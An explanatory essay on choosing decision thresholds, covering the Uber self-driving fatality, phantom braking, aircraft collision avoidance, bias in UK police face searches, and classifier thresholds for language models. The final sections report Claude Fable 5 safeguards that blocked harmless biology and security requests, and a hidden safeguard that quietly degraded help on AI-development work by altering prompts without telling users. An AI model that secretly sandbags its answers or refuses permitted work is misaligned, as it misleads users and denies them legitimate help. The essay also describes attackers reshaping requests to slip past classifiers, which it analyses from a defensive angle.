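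Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane, and the evidence of a collision course persisted for seconds, but the system kept discarding it because its label for her changed. An object's position and movement usually matter more for braking than its label, so a persistence rule has the same weakness if it counts consecutive frames of "pedestrian" and restarts whenever the model switches to "bicycle".

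At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around an object it had classified as stationary. By 1.2 seconds, steering around it was no longer possible, and the system classified the situation as an emergency. Uber's software then began "action suppression", a one-second pause that held back the planned braking so that the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the pause because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. Its test cars had previously been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 25 of these, another vehicle had hit the Uber car from behind, but the figures do not show how many followed needless braking.

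The pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact. Even then the system did not brake hard, because it allowed emergency braking only if that would avoid the collision completely. The braking also had to stay within limits of 7 metres per second squared of deceleration and 5 metres per second cubed of jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up. Otherwise, the system sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car struck Herzberg at 39 mph, according to the NTSB's final report. It had slowed from 45 mph only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

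Removing the one-second pause alone would have changed little. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from Herzberg. The system could no longer avoid the collision within its limits, so it would only have sounded the alert and begun its gentle slowdown one second earlier. If the rules had also allowed braking that could only reduce the impact speed, a rough calculation suggests the car would have hit her at about 35 mph with the jerk limit of 5, or about 23 mph with the limit of 20 that Uber adopted later. The same calculation suggests the car could have stopped within its original limits if the system had predicted her path correctly 2.5 seconds before impact. The car was then about 48 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop, plus the distance it would have travelled before the brakes responded.

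The largest loss of time therefore came between detecting an object and recognising a collision course, and the braking rules then used up most of the time left. The model's classifications were also wrong, but detecting only that some object was moving into the vehicle's lane would have given the system enough information to brake.

The NTSB gave a different weight to the human and the machine. As the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* sets out, the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. The board listed these contributing factors:

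- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of adequate measures against operators' complacency about automation, all of which the board attributed to an inadequate safety culture
- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing by Arizona's transport department

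The board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a police re-enactment four nights later, in which a driver could see an officer standing at the spot from at least 194 metres away. Uber relied on the operator to handle the emergencies it had stopped the software from handling, although people supervising automation tend to lose attention. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking in autonomous mode, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. The NTSB criticised both the ban on braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable impact and the loss of Volvo's system as a backup.

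After the crash, Uber removed the pause, let the system brake to make a crash less severe, kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. When Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through the new software, the system identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The replay tested only one case, and the engineers already knew the correct response. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but by August 2019 its cars had driven at no more than 25 mph, and the testing that resumed in December 2018 was limited to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. This driving was too limited to show how often the new software would brake needlessly on faster and more varied roads.

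### Braking for nothing

Uber had good reason to fear needless braking. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has investigated it in several makes of car. The most serious reports concern Honda's CR-V and Accord. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) counts 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related to it. In April 2024 NHTSA upgraded its Honda investigation to an engineering analysis, which Quartz's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* describes as the last step before it can seek a recall.

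In January 2025 NHTSA opened another engineering analysis, of about 295,000 Honda Insight and Passport cars, after 475 reports and three alleged crashes. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* (2025) lists the analysis as pending, with no recall yet. Honda told investigators that some customers may not have understood the system and its limits. According to TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem* (2025), Honda dealers could not reproduce the fault and told owners that the system had operated normally.

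Honda's answer may be correct in some cases. If a car ahead turns off slowly, the system may brake because a collision is still possible, while the driver can see that the road will be clear in time. Engineers might count that as a correct activation, while the driver might consider it false. Either way, the driver behind has to react to a sudden stop, so a braking rule that follows its specification can still be unsafe.

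NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y in February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026 (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026). The investigation covered 695,000 cars, and the regulator had received 1,182 complaints but no reports of crashes or injuries. According to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026), the cars lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speeds under cruise control or Tesla's driver-assistance systems, but did not stop or leave their lane. People called the problem phantom braking, but it did not involve automatic emergency braking.

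Complaints rose after Tesla stopped using radar in 2021 and relied on cameras alone. They also rose after a recall that year drew attention to the problem, so the sensor change may not explain the whole rise. Tesla issued software updates in early 2022. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) gives 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the probe closed. Complaints are a poor measure of the false positive rate because many drivers never report an event that does no damage. Even so, the sharp fall and the absence of crashes support the regulator's decision to close the case.

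A longer persistence rule would not prevent every needless stop. *NHTSA*, a report in the trucking publication Land Line, mentions drivers who blamed false activations on the shadow of an overpass or on guardrails along a curve, both of which can stay in view for many frames. NHTSA began investigating certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle present. Some trucks stopped completely in their lane, and the investigation was still open in November 2026.

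### How the US standard tests braking

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA issued in 2024, requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. Testers drive the finished car at a target and check whether it stops, which tests the sensors, the model, the braking rule and the brakes together. The standard does not prescribe a score, a threshold or a number of frames.

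*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises the rule's main requirements. A car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically at speeds up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and up to 45 mph when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000 injuries.

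The system has to decide earlier at higher speeds. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 25 mph can stop in time if it starts braking 0.8 seconds before it would hit. At 62 mph it has to start 2 seconds before. The obstacle is then about 55 metres away, and the driver has more time left to steer round it, so the evidence that they will collide is weaker. A manufacturer can meet the requirement with better sensors and models. Lowering the threshold or shortening the persistence rule could also help, but would cause more needless braking.

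The standard guards against this with two tests for false activation, both at about 50 mph. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadwork trenches. In the other, it drives between cars parked on either side of its lane. The car fails either test if the system adds braking of 0.25 g or more, about 2.5 metres per second squared. The tests cover two well-known triggers, but a system that passes both could still brake for others, such as the shadow of an overpass, and the tests cannot measure how often a car brakes needlessly in ordinary driving.

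Most manufacturers must currently comply by 1 September 2029, and small-volume ones have an extra year. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving these dates to 2031 and 2032. The headline of its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests the change is complete, but the text describes a proposed rule that is open for comment, so the 2029 date applies until NHTSA adopts the rule.

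NHTSA wants to delay the stricter standard because 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. It has also asked for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and said it puts road users at further risk. Almost all new light vehicles already have some form of automatic braking, so the delay would postpone the improvement from today's systems to the stricter standard. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many needless stops the stricter systems would cause, so the data on false activations matter as much as the crash tests.

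### Choosing an action by its cost over time

Aircraft collision avoidance involves the same choice between acting now and waiting for better evidence. TCAS II, the system on most airliners, estimates the time until two aircraft are closest to each other. If that time falls below a threshold of 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, and the aircraft are likely to pass too close vertically, the system tells the pilot to climb or descend.

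ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed as a successor with MIT Lincoln Laboratory and others, replaces these fixed thresholds with a comparison of costs. For each possible advisory, including none, it estimates the cost now plus the expected cost of everything that may follow:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′).

Here, s is the present situation, a is the advisory and c is its immediate cost. P is the probability that the situation will be s′ a moment later, and the last term is the cost of the best advisory available then. Engineers calculate these values in advance, working backwards from the moment of closest approach, and store them in tables. In flight, the exact positions and speeds are uncertain, so the system averages the table values over the likely situations and chooses the advisory with the lowest average. It repeats this about once a second.

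This differs from the one-off cost formula, which compares acting now with never acting. Suppose, as an invented example, that a collision costs 10,000 units and an advisory costs 1. With no action, the chance of a collision is 1%, so the expected cost is 100. An advisory now would cut that chance to 0.01%, making the expected cost 2, with 1 unit for the advisory and 1 for the remaining collision risk. Acting now is therefore the better choice under the formula.

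But the system can also wait five seconds. In nine cases out of ten, the other aircraft will have levelled off and no advisory will be needed. In the tenth, the pilot will need a sharper manoeuvre, which counts as a loss of 3 units. If that manoeuvre leaves a 0.05% chance of a collision, waiting has an expected loss of 0.1 × (3 + 5) = 0.8, and the system should wait. If it leaves a 0.2% chance, the expected loss is 0.1 × (3 + 20) = 2.3, and the system should act now. The probability of a collision without action is 1% in both cases, so no single threshold on that probability could give the right answer in both.

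ACAS X also penalizes strengthening an advisory and reversing it from climb to descend. These penalties work like hysteresis, because a small change in the estimates will rarely justify telling a pilot to do the opposite of what the system advised a second earlier. The system can still change its advice if the danger becomes great enough.

Uber's system paused for one second regardless of what the car could still do afterwards. A second of checking might do little harm when a hazard is five seconds away, but in Tempe it left 0.2 seconds, too little for any manoeuvre to help much. A calculation like that of ACAS X would have counted this loss against waiting, provided the system had first predicted Herzberg's path correctly.

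Someone still has to set the method's penalties, and its tables are only as good as their assumptions about how aircraft move and how quickly pilots respond. The method also has the advantage that most aircraft it has to avoid carry transponders, which answer its radio signals and report their altitude. A car has to infer from camera, radar or lidar data that a pedestrian is there at all, and the pedestrian can stop or turn within a single step.

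## One threshold for different groups: the UK police face database

A threshold's detection rate and false positive rate are averages over everyone the system processes, so they can hide large differences between groups. The face search in the UK's Police National Database is a well-documented example. The UK's national measurement institute tested the search's error rates by sex, age and ethnicity. Police chiefs raised the threshold because of the differences the institute found, then lowered it again.

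### From a photograph to a list of candidates

A search starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person from a source such as a security camera, a doorbell or social media. Software compares it with every photograph in a gallery of custody images, which police take of people they detain. Each comparison produces a similarity score. The software discards photographs that score below the face-match threshold, ranks the rest and returns those with the highest scores as a candidate list.

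The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports a gallery of about 19 million images and about 25,000 searches a month. A trained operator looks through the candidates and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who checks it again. Police must treat the match as intelligence rather than evidence and look for other evidence before acting.

A false match in a database search may make someone in the gallery a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with, whereas in live street scanning it affects a passer-by. Wilding and Milmo report in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the gallery includes large numbers of people whom police never charged with a crime.

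### The laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, the software behind the national database, on photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. Some photographs were custody-style portraits, and others were selfies or pictures taken with a phone or camera, indoors and outdoors. The gallery held about 180,000 custody images, roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men.

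In 3,513 searches, the gallery held another photograph of the person in the probe image. The detection rate is the share of these searches that returned that photograph. In another 3,914 searches, the gallery held no photograph of the person in the probe image, so any candidate returned was wrong. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that returned at least one candidate.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. When the person is not in the gallery, however, the software returns the most similar strangers, and only a threshold can make it return an empty list instead.

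| Threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |

Judged by these averages, 0.80 looks like a reasonable choice. The rates for separate groups look very different.

| Group | False positive rate at 0.80 | Detection rate at 0.80 | Detection rate at 0.90 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
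| Asian women | 3.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.80, detection rates hardly differed between groups, but a search for a Black woman who was not in the database was far more likely to return a stranger than a search for a white woman who was not in it. The false positive rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over. At 0.90 there were no false matches in any group, but miss rates now differed between groups, with the software missing 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men.

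Newspapers have reported that false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. The data strongly support the direction of that difference but not its size. The published rates imply that the 0.1% for white women comes from about one false match in 800 searches, so one more would have halved the ratio. The rate for Black women has a 95% interval of about 5% to 15%, which is about twice as wide as it would be if the searches were independent. This suggests that the software repeatedly found false matches for some of the 60 women and none for others.

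### How a small shift in scores produces a large gap

When the person sought is absent, the highest score in the gallery determines whether the search returns a false match. Suppose these highest scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups, centred on 0.65 for white women and 0.73 for Black women. These invented curves come close to the measured false positive rates:

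| Threshold | White women, measured | White women, bell curve | Black women, measured | Black women, bell curve |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.9% | 8.1% |
| 0.75 | 3.2% | 2.3% | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| 0.70 | 14.9% | 15.9% | 71.6% | 72.6% |

A shift of only 0.08 is therefore enough to explain the gap. A threshold of 0.80 is three standard deviations above the centre for white women, so almost none of their scores exceed it, but it is 1.4 above the centre for Black women. As the threshold rises, both rates shrink but the ratio between them grows. At 0.70 the measured ratio is about 5, but most searches for Black women who are not in the database return a false match. A report that gives only the ratio could make the stricter setting look worse, although it produces fewer false matches in every group.

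Scores for true matches can also differ between groups. Black men had few false matches at 0.80, but their detection rate fell furthest when the threshold rose to 0.90, so a larger share of their true matches must have scored between those values. The same software can therefore be biased against one group by producing too many false matches and against another by missing too many true ones.

The laboratory did not test why the scores differ. A common explanation is that a network is worse at telling apart faces from groups that were rare in its training photographs. Checking this would require access to the training data or to versions of the model trained on different mixes of faces.

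### What a larger gallery does

Every photograph in the gallery is another chance for a stranger to score above the threshold. If each comparison has a probability f of producing a false match, and the comparisons are independent, the false positive rate for a search of N photographs is

F = 1 − (1 − f)^N.

A rate of 2.7% with 180,000 photographs implies an f of about 1 in 6.6 million. With 19 million photographs, the same f and threshold would give a false match in about 94% of searches for people who are not in the database. At a threshold of 0.85, the same increase in photographs would raise the rate from 0.2% to about 19%.

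These figures are too high, because comparisons are not independent and some people resemble strangers in the gallery much more than others do. Applying the formula separately to Asian, Black and white people lowers the 94% to about 57%, and differences between individuals would lower it further. The National Physical Laboratory tested the threshold on only one gallery size, 180,000 photographs, so its results do not establish the true figure for the national database or give any assurance about a gallery a hundred times larger.

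The mix of people in the gallery also matters, because most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image. The test gallery had equal numbers from six groups. If the national gallery had the same mix as the arrest figures that the laboratory used, it would contain about 190,000 photographs of Black women and 2.5 million of white women. That is about 6 times as many photographs of Black women as in the test gallery, and 84 times as many of white women. Both groups would get more false matches in real searches, but the gap between them could be much narrower than in the test.

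Police also do not search for equal numbers of people from each group. The laboratory recalculated its results for probe images with the same demographic mix as arrests, using a threshold of 0.70 and the balanced gallery. White men would then make up about 69% of the people searched for but 29% of the top false candidates. For Asian men, the shares would be 7% and 27%. With equal numbers of searches for each group, white men would make up 4% of the false candidates and Black women 37%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can affect the balance of candidates more than differences in how the software performs across groups.

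### The threshold change of 2024

Police chiefs learned of the differences in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change.

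The stricter setting did not last long, though accounts of the dates differ. Wilding and Boffey put the reversal in the month after the order. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* summarises a 2026 report by HM Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces. It says the council told chief constables about the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold again later that month.

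The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use. But the Home Office says that, at the operational setting, the system finds more than 99% of people who are in the gallery. In the laboratory's test, it found 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so police are probably using a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% would leave officers with no candidates in another 10,500 searches. How much was lost depends on how many of those searches had returned the right person. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed about 7% of correct matches. If the same was true for police images, and every search that still returned candidates included the right person, then at most about 15% of all searches had returned the right person before the change, and at least about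 41% had returned only strangers.

But real probe images are often lower quality than the laboratory's. A blurred face seen from above gets a lower score even against the right photograph, so a higher threshold can remove many correct matches. The inspectorate found that the change reduced both false positives and successful matches. Without separate counts, nobody can tell whether most of the leads the forces lost were useful or false.

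According to the council's own documents, which Wilding and Boffey saw, the higher threshold significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex but seriously damaged operational effectiveness. The police had a legitimate concern, because a missed match can leave a violent offender unidentified. But the inspectorate found that forces generally could not show that face searches had improved their performance. Although forces had good evidence that the higher threshold gave them fewer candidates, they had much weaker evidence that it led them to solve fewer crimes.

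Pete Fussey, a professor who formerly reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak reason for overriding fundamental rights. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only about a week before publishing its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), which calls the failure to tell it earlier "disappointing". If an outside body had known about the change in 2024, it could have asked for the missing counts before police reversed the change.

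### What is known about harm

A false candidate does not by itself lead to an arrest, and two people are supposed to reject it first. The Home Office relies on these checks, and police reissued their training and guidance after the test. The checks are difficult because the software has picked the most similar faces out of 19 million, so a reviewer sees the strangers who are easiest to mistake for the person in the probe image. Automation bias may add to the difficulty.

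By November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to the documents Wilding and Boffey saw. In its 2026 report, the inspectorate could not establish with certainty whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, but it found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on a match, which "led to inappropriate investigative action" (quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*).

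The absence of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence of safety because the records are poor. Each force is supposed to audit 1% of its face searches. Of the 43 forces whose results LBC reported, 2 audited the required number, 10 audited more, 22 sent incomplete figures or none, 7 had not appointed an auditor, and 2 had an auditor without access to the database. A match does not count as legal evidence of identity, but in a survey of 779 database users, roughly a third were wrong or unsure about this.

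The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee police forces, said in 2025 that it had seen no evidence of harm to individuals, but that this was "more by luck than design", according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch cites two wrongful arrests after face searches, one of a man whom police held for nine hours, but does not link either arrest to the national database. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* calls the searches a valuable tool when police use them appropriately. It says that police have taken steps to address the bias but need to do more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrests.

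The inspectorate also found that the gallery contained custody images police should already have deleted. Deleting them would protect the people in them from false matches without changing the threshold, and would slightly reduce the number of comparisons in every search.

### Why every kind of equality cannot hold at once

Equal accuracy across groups can be defined in several ways. One definition requires equal detection and false positive rates. Another requires equal precision, so that a match is equally likely to be right whichever group the person belongs to. A third requires calibration within each group, so that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a correct match in every group. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect system cannot meet all three definitions.

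In a face search, the base rate is the share of searches for people who have a photograph in the gallery. It may differ between groups because police have arrested a larger share of some groups than of others. Precision falls as the base rate falls, so two groups with the same error rates but different base rates cannot have the same precision. Suppose, for simplicity, that each search returns at most one candidate. With a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, precision is 99% for a group with a base rate of 50%, but 92% for a group with a base rate of 10%. Raising the second group's precision to 99% without losing any detections would require reducing its false positive rate to 0.11%, and the two groups' error rates would no longer be equal.

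Calibration also conflicts with equal error rates. For one group, let π be the base rate, m₁ the average score of real events and m₀ the average score of harmless cases. If the scores are calibrated, their overall average equals the base rate:

π × m₁ + (1 − π) × m₀ = π,

which rearranges to

π / (1 − π) = m₀ / (1 − m₁).

If two groups have equal error rates at every threshold, their scores have the same distributions, so m₀ and m₁ are the same in both. The equation then gives both groups the same base rate. The only exception is a perfect model, where m₀ is 0 and m₁ is 1. The right-hand side is then 0/0, so any base rate is possible.

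This result does not excuse the gap in false positive rates in the laboratory's test, because that gap came from the scores themselves and better software can reduce it. Differences in base rates cannot have caused it, since the laboratory calculated the rates only from searches for people who were not in the gallery. The theorem applies to the imperfections that remain, where someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most. Equal false positive rates are a reasonable priority for people in the gallery who may become suspects by mistake. An officer deciding how far to trust a match would care more about precision.

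### A stricter threshold for everyone

Raising the common threshold reduces false matches in every group and requires no information about anyone's ethnicity. On the laboratory's photographs, raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced false positives from 2.7% to 0.2% and detections from 99.0% to 97.4%. The remaining differences in false positives between groups were too small for the laboratory to judge statistically significant. The drop in false positives seems worth the lost detections, though the trade-off may be less favourable with poor images and a gallery of 19 million.

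The extra misses also differ by group. At a threshold of 0.85, the software found 99.6% of Asian men in the gallery and 95.3% of Black men. A miss seldom harms the person in the probe image, but it can harm the victim of the crime and anyone the offender attacks next. The harm also depends on the crime. Police could justify a lower threshold in a murder inquiry, where several officers have time to check each candidate, than in a search for a shoplifter, but a single national setting does not allow for that difference.

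### Separate thresholds for separate groups

The argument for group-specific thresholds is that the same similarity score is stronger evidence of a match for some groups than for others. Searches for Black women often turn up a stranger who scores 0.80, but searches for white women rarely do. If each type of error does the same harm in both groups, the cost formula gives one threshold on the probability of a correct match, which can mean different thresholds on the raw similarity score.

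In the laboratory's results, thresholds of 0.80 for white people and Black men, and 0.85 for Black women and Asian people, would keep the false positive rate at or below 1.2% and the detection rate at or above 98.0% in all six groups. With a single threshold of 0.85, the highest false positive rate would be the same, but the lowest detection rate would be 95.3%. The estimated gain is modest, and slightly optimistic because it comes from the same data used to choose the thresholds.

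Group thresholds would be difficult to apply in real searches. The laboratory knew how its volunteers described their own ethnicity, but police do not know this about a stranger on a security camera. An officer would have to guess it, or another classifier would have to estimate it, and a mistake would lead to the wrong threshold being used. There is no obvious threshold for people of mixed ethnicity, and the groups would need to be divided further by age. The wide interval for Black women also suggests large differences between individuals, which a group threshold would ignore. Using a person's race to decide how much evidence is enough would also invite legal challenges, even if it made error rates more equal.

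Engineers could avoid using group labels by comparing each candidate's score with the others from the same search. A score of 0.81 is weak evidence of a match if the probe image also scores near 0.80 against hundreds of other people, but stronger evidence if the next highest score is 0.60. This method could also correct for differences between individuals, but it would need its own test on police images.

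### A better model

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) repeated the test with the software chosen to replace Cognitec's. Idemia's scores use a different scale. True matches scored between 3,981 and 18,922, while the highest wrong score in each search was between 1,077 and 3,051. Because the ranges did not overlap, any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 gave a detection rate of 100% and no false matches in any group.

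Differences reappeared at thresholds outside that range. At 2,010, the false positive rate was 5% overall, 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although the differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant. At 7,727, the software found 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men, a significant difference. The new software therefore still scores some groups differently, but on these photographs the scores for true and false matches are far enough apart to set a threshold that avoids the problem.

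That is a large improvement, but finding no errors among 401 people does not prove that the rate is zero. If false matches cluster in particular people, it makes more sense to apply the rule of three to the number of people than to the number of searches. With no false matches among 60 Black women, up to about 5% of Black women could still be prone to them.

The larger gallery will also raise the highest scores among wrong matches. Between thresholds of 1,860 and 2,343, the false positive rate fell from 10% to 1%. If it kept falling tenfold every 483 points, and the comparisons were independent, a threshold of 3,500 would give a false match in roughly 0.4% of searches for people absent from a gallery of 19 million. This is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that gallery size alone would not make false matches common at that threshold. Poor probe images may be a bigger problem because they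 could bring the scores of true matches below 3,500, which would renew pressure to lower the threshold.

The Home Office plans to use the Idemia software in a new national facial matching service, and in December 2025 it expected to start operational tests early in 2026. The inspectorate's 2026 report still described the new software as a future improvement, and recommended that the Home Office set up the national system by December 2027. Until that system is running, police have to choose a threshold for the old software. They could take past searches in which they later confirmed the person's identity, rerun them at several thresholds, and count the correct and wrong candidates that each threshold removes for each group. Those counts would show what the forces lost when the council raised the threshold in 2024.

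## Setting a threshold when some users intend harm

A tumour looks the same on a scan whatever threshold a hospital chooses, but someone who wants a language model's help with an attack may respond to the threshold by changing the request until the system answers it. Researchers call it strategic classification when people who know or can guess how a system will judge them change what it sees to get the result they want.

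### How adaptation raises the miss rate

Suppose a person can lower the score of a harmful request, but each unit of reduction costs them k in effort, and an answer is worth b to them. With a threshold of τ, they will make the effort for a request with score s if

k × (s − τ) < b, or s < τ + b / k.

People who intend harm therefore face an effective threshold of τ + b / k, while harmless users who make no such effort still face τ.

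In the invented example of 1,000 cases, suppose the 100 real events are requests from people who intend harm, and they can each lower a score by up to 0.3. Adaptation then changes the misses but not the false alarms:

| Threshold | False alarms | Misses on past cases | Misses after adaptation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 45 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 180 | 5 | 20 |

An operator who can accept 20 misses would choose a threshold of 0.5 based on past cases. Once people adapt, the operator needs a threshold of 0.2 to stay within that limit, which produces four times as many false alarms.

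A larger sample of past cases would not correct the error in the estimated miss rate. The statistical guarantees for thresholds assume that future cases come from the same source as the test cases, but attackers change their requests in response to the threshold. Records from the running system are also hard to interpret, because a fall in flagged requests could mean that attackers gave up or that they learned to avoid being flagged. Developers therefore pay testers to adapt as an attacker would. This gives a better estimate of the miss rate, but a real attacker may have more time, money or skill than the testers.

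### The safety margin

A safety margin is a threshold set so low that the system flags many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request must "look very clearly safe" to avoid triggering the company's classifiers.

The difference in harm between the two errors can justify a margin even if nobody adapts. If missing one harmful request does as much harm, on average, as 10,000 needless interventions, the cost formula puts the threshold at about 0.0001. The system should flag a request even if only 1 in 2,000 like it is harmful.

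A margin can also limit the harm from users who adapt to the classifier. Someone who slightly lowers a request's score, or finds a narrow flaw in the classifier, may get only requests inside the margin through, and these can do little damage. But this protection depends on the scores reflecting the danger. Widening the margin will not stop a harmful request that gets a confidently low score. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that sophisticated actors can make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

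### Claude Fable 5 at launch

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a language model for general use. It also gave a small number of vetted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic thought the model could give real help to people planning cyberattacks or biological weapons, so it gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch and blocked almost all biology queries.

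Anthropic later divided cybersecurity requests into four categories. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk uses that also have a legitimate purpose, such as testing a company's defences by breaking in. Fable 5's classifiers allow many low-risk uses, such as looking for software flaws that other tools can already find, but block a large fraction of them as a safety margin. The classifiers are meant to allow benign work, such as debugging, but they block some of it because of the same margin.

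When a classifier flagged a request to Claude Fable 5, the system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model with its own safeguards, and told the user. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) write in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 had to set up this hand-over themselves, or their users got a refusal. They also write that Anthropic tuned the safeguards first for robustness, so harmless technical work would sometimes trigger them.

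A false positive does less harm when the system hands the request to a second model than when it refuses, because the user still gets an answer. If a hand-over does a tenth as much harm to a harmless user as a refusal, the cost formula gives a threshold about ten times lower. A wide margin is therefore easier to justify for hand-overs than for refusals.

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered hand-overs in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, saw hand-overs on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. Both figures can be right because test tasks differ from everyday sessions.

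A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief interpreted the 5% as a false positive rate and said that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards much more often in testing. Anthropic's figure is the share of all sessions that had a hand-over, whether or not it was warranted. It also averages over all users. If biologists accounted for 2% of sessions and had a hand-over in every one, they would add only two percentage points to the total.

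Users soon reported that harmless requests triggered the safeguards. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz said in June that standard cancer terminology was enough to trigger them. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* describes similar complaints in July about questions on metamorphosis, mitochondria and open problems in cancer research. The notice to users said that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe work.

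Screenshots like these prove that such errors happened, but not how often. They also do not show that the classifier failed at its task. Anthropic had chosen to block nearly all biology, so the classifier may have applied the rule correctly when it flagged a question about caterpillars, even though the flag was a false positive for the purpose of preventing weapons.

### Safeguards that users could not see

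At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that gave users no notice. According to *Behold Mythos!*, if a request concerned developing highly capable AI, such as designing training systems or specialised chips, the system made its help less effective by methods such as altering the prompt. Anthropic disclosed this in the technical report it published with the model. It estimated that the limits would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026), and argued that they would keep it from helping those most willing to break its terms.

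Critics replied that hidden limits obstruct legitimate research and make it impossible to measure the model's real performance. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would replace the hidden limits with a visible hand-over to Opus 4.8.

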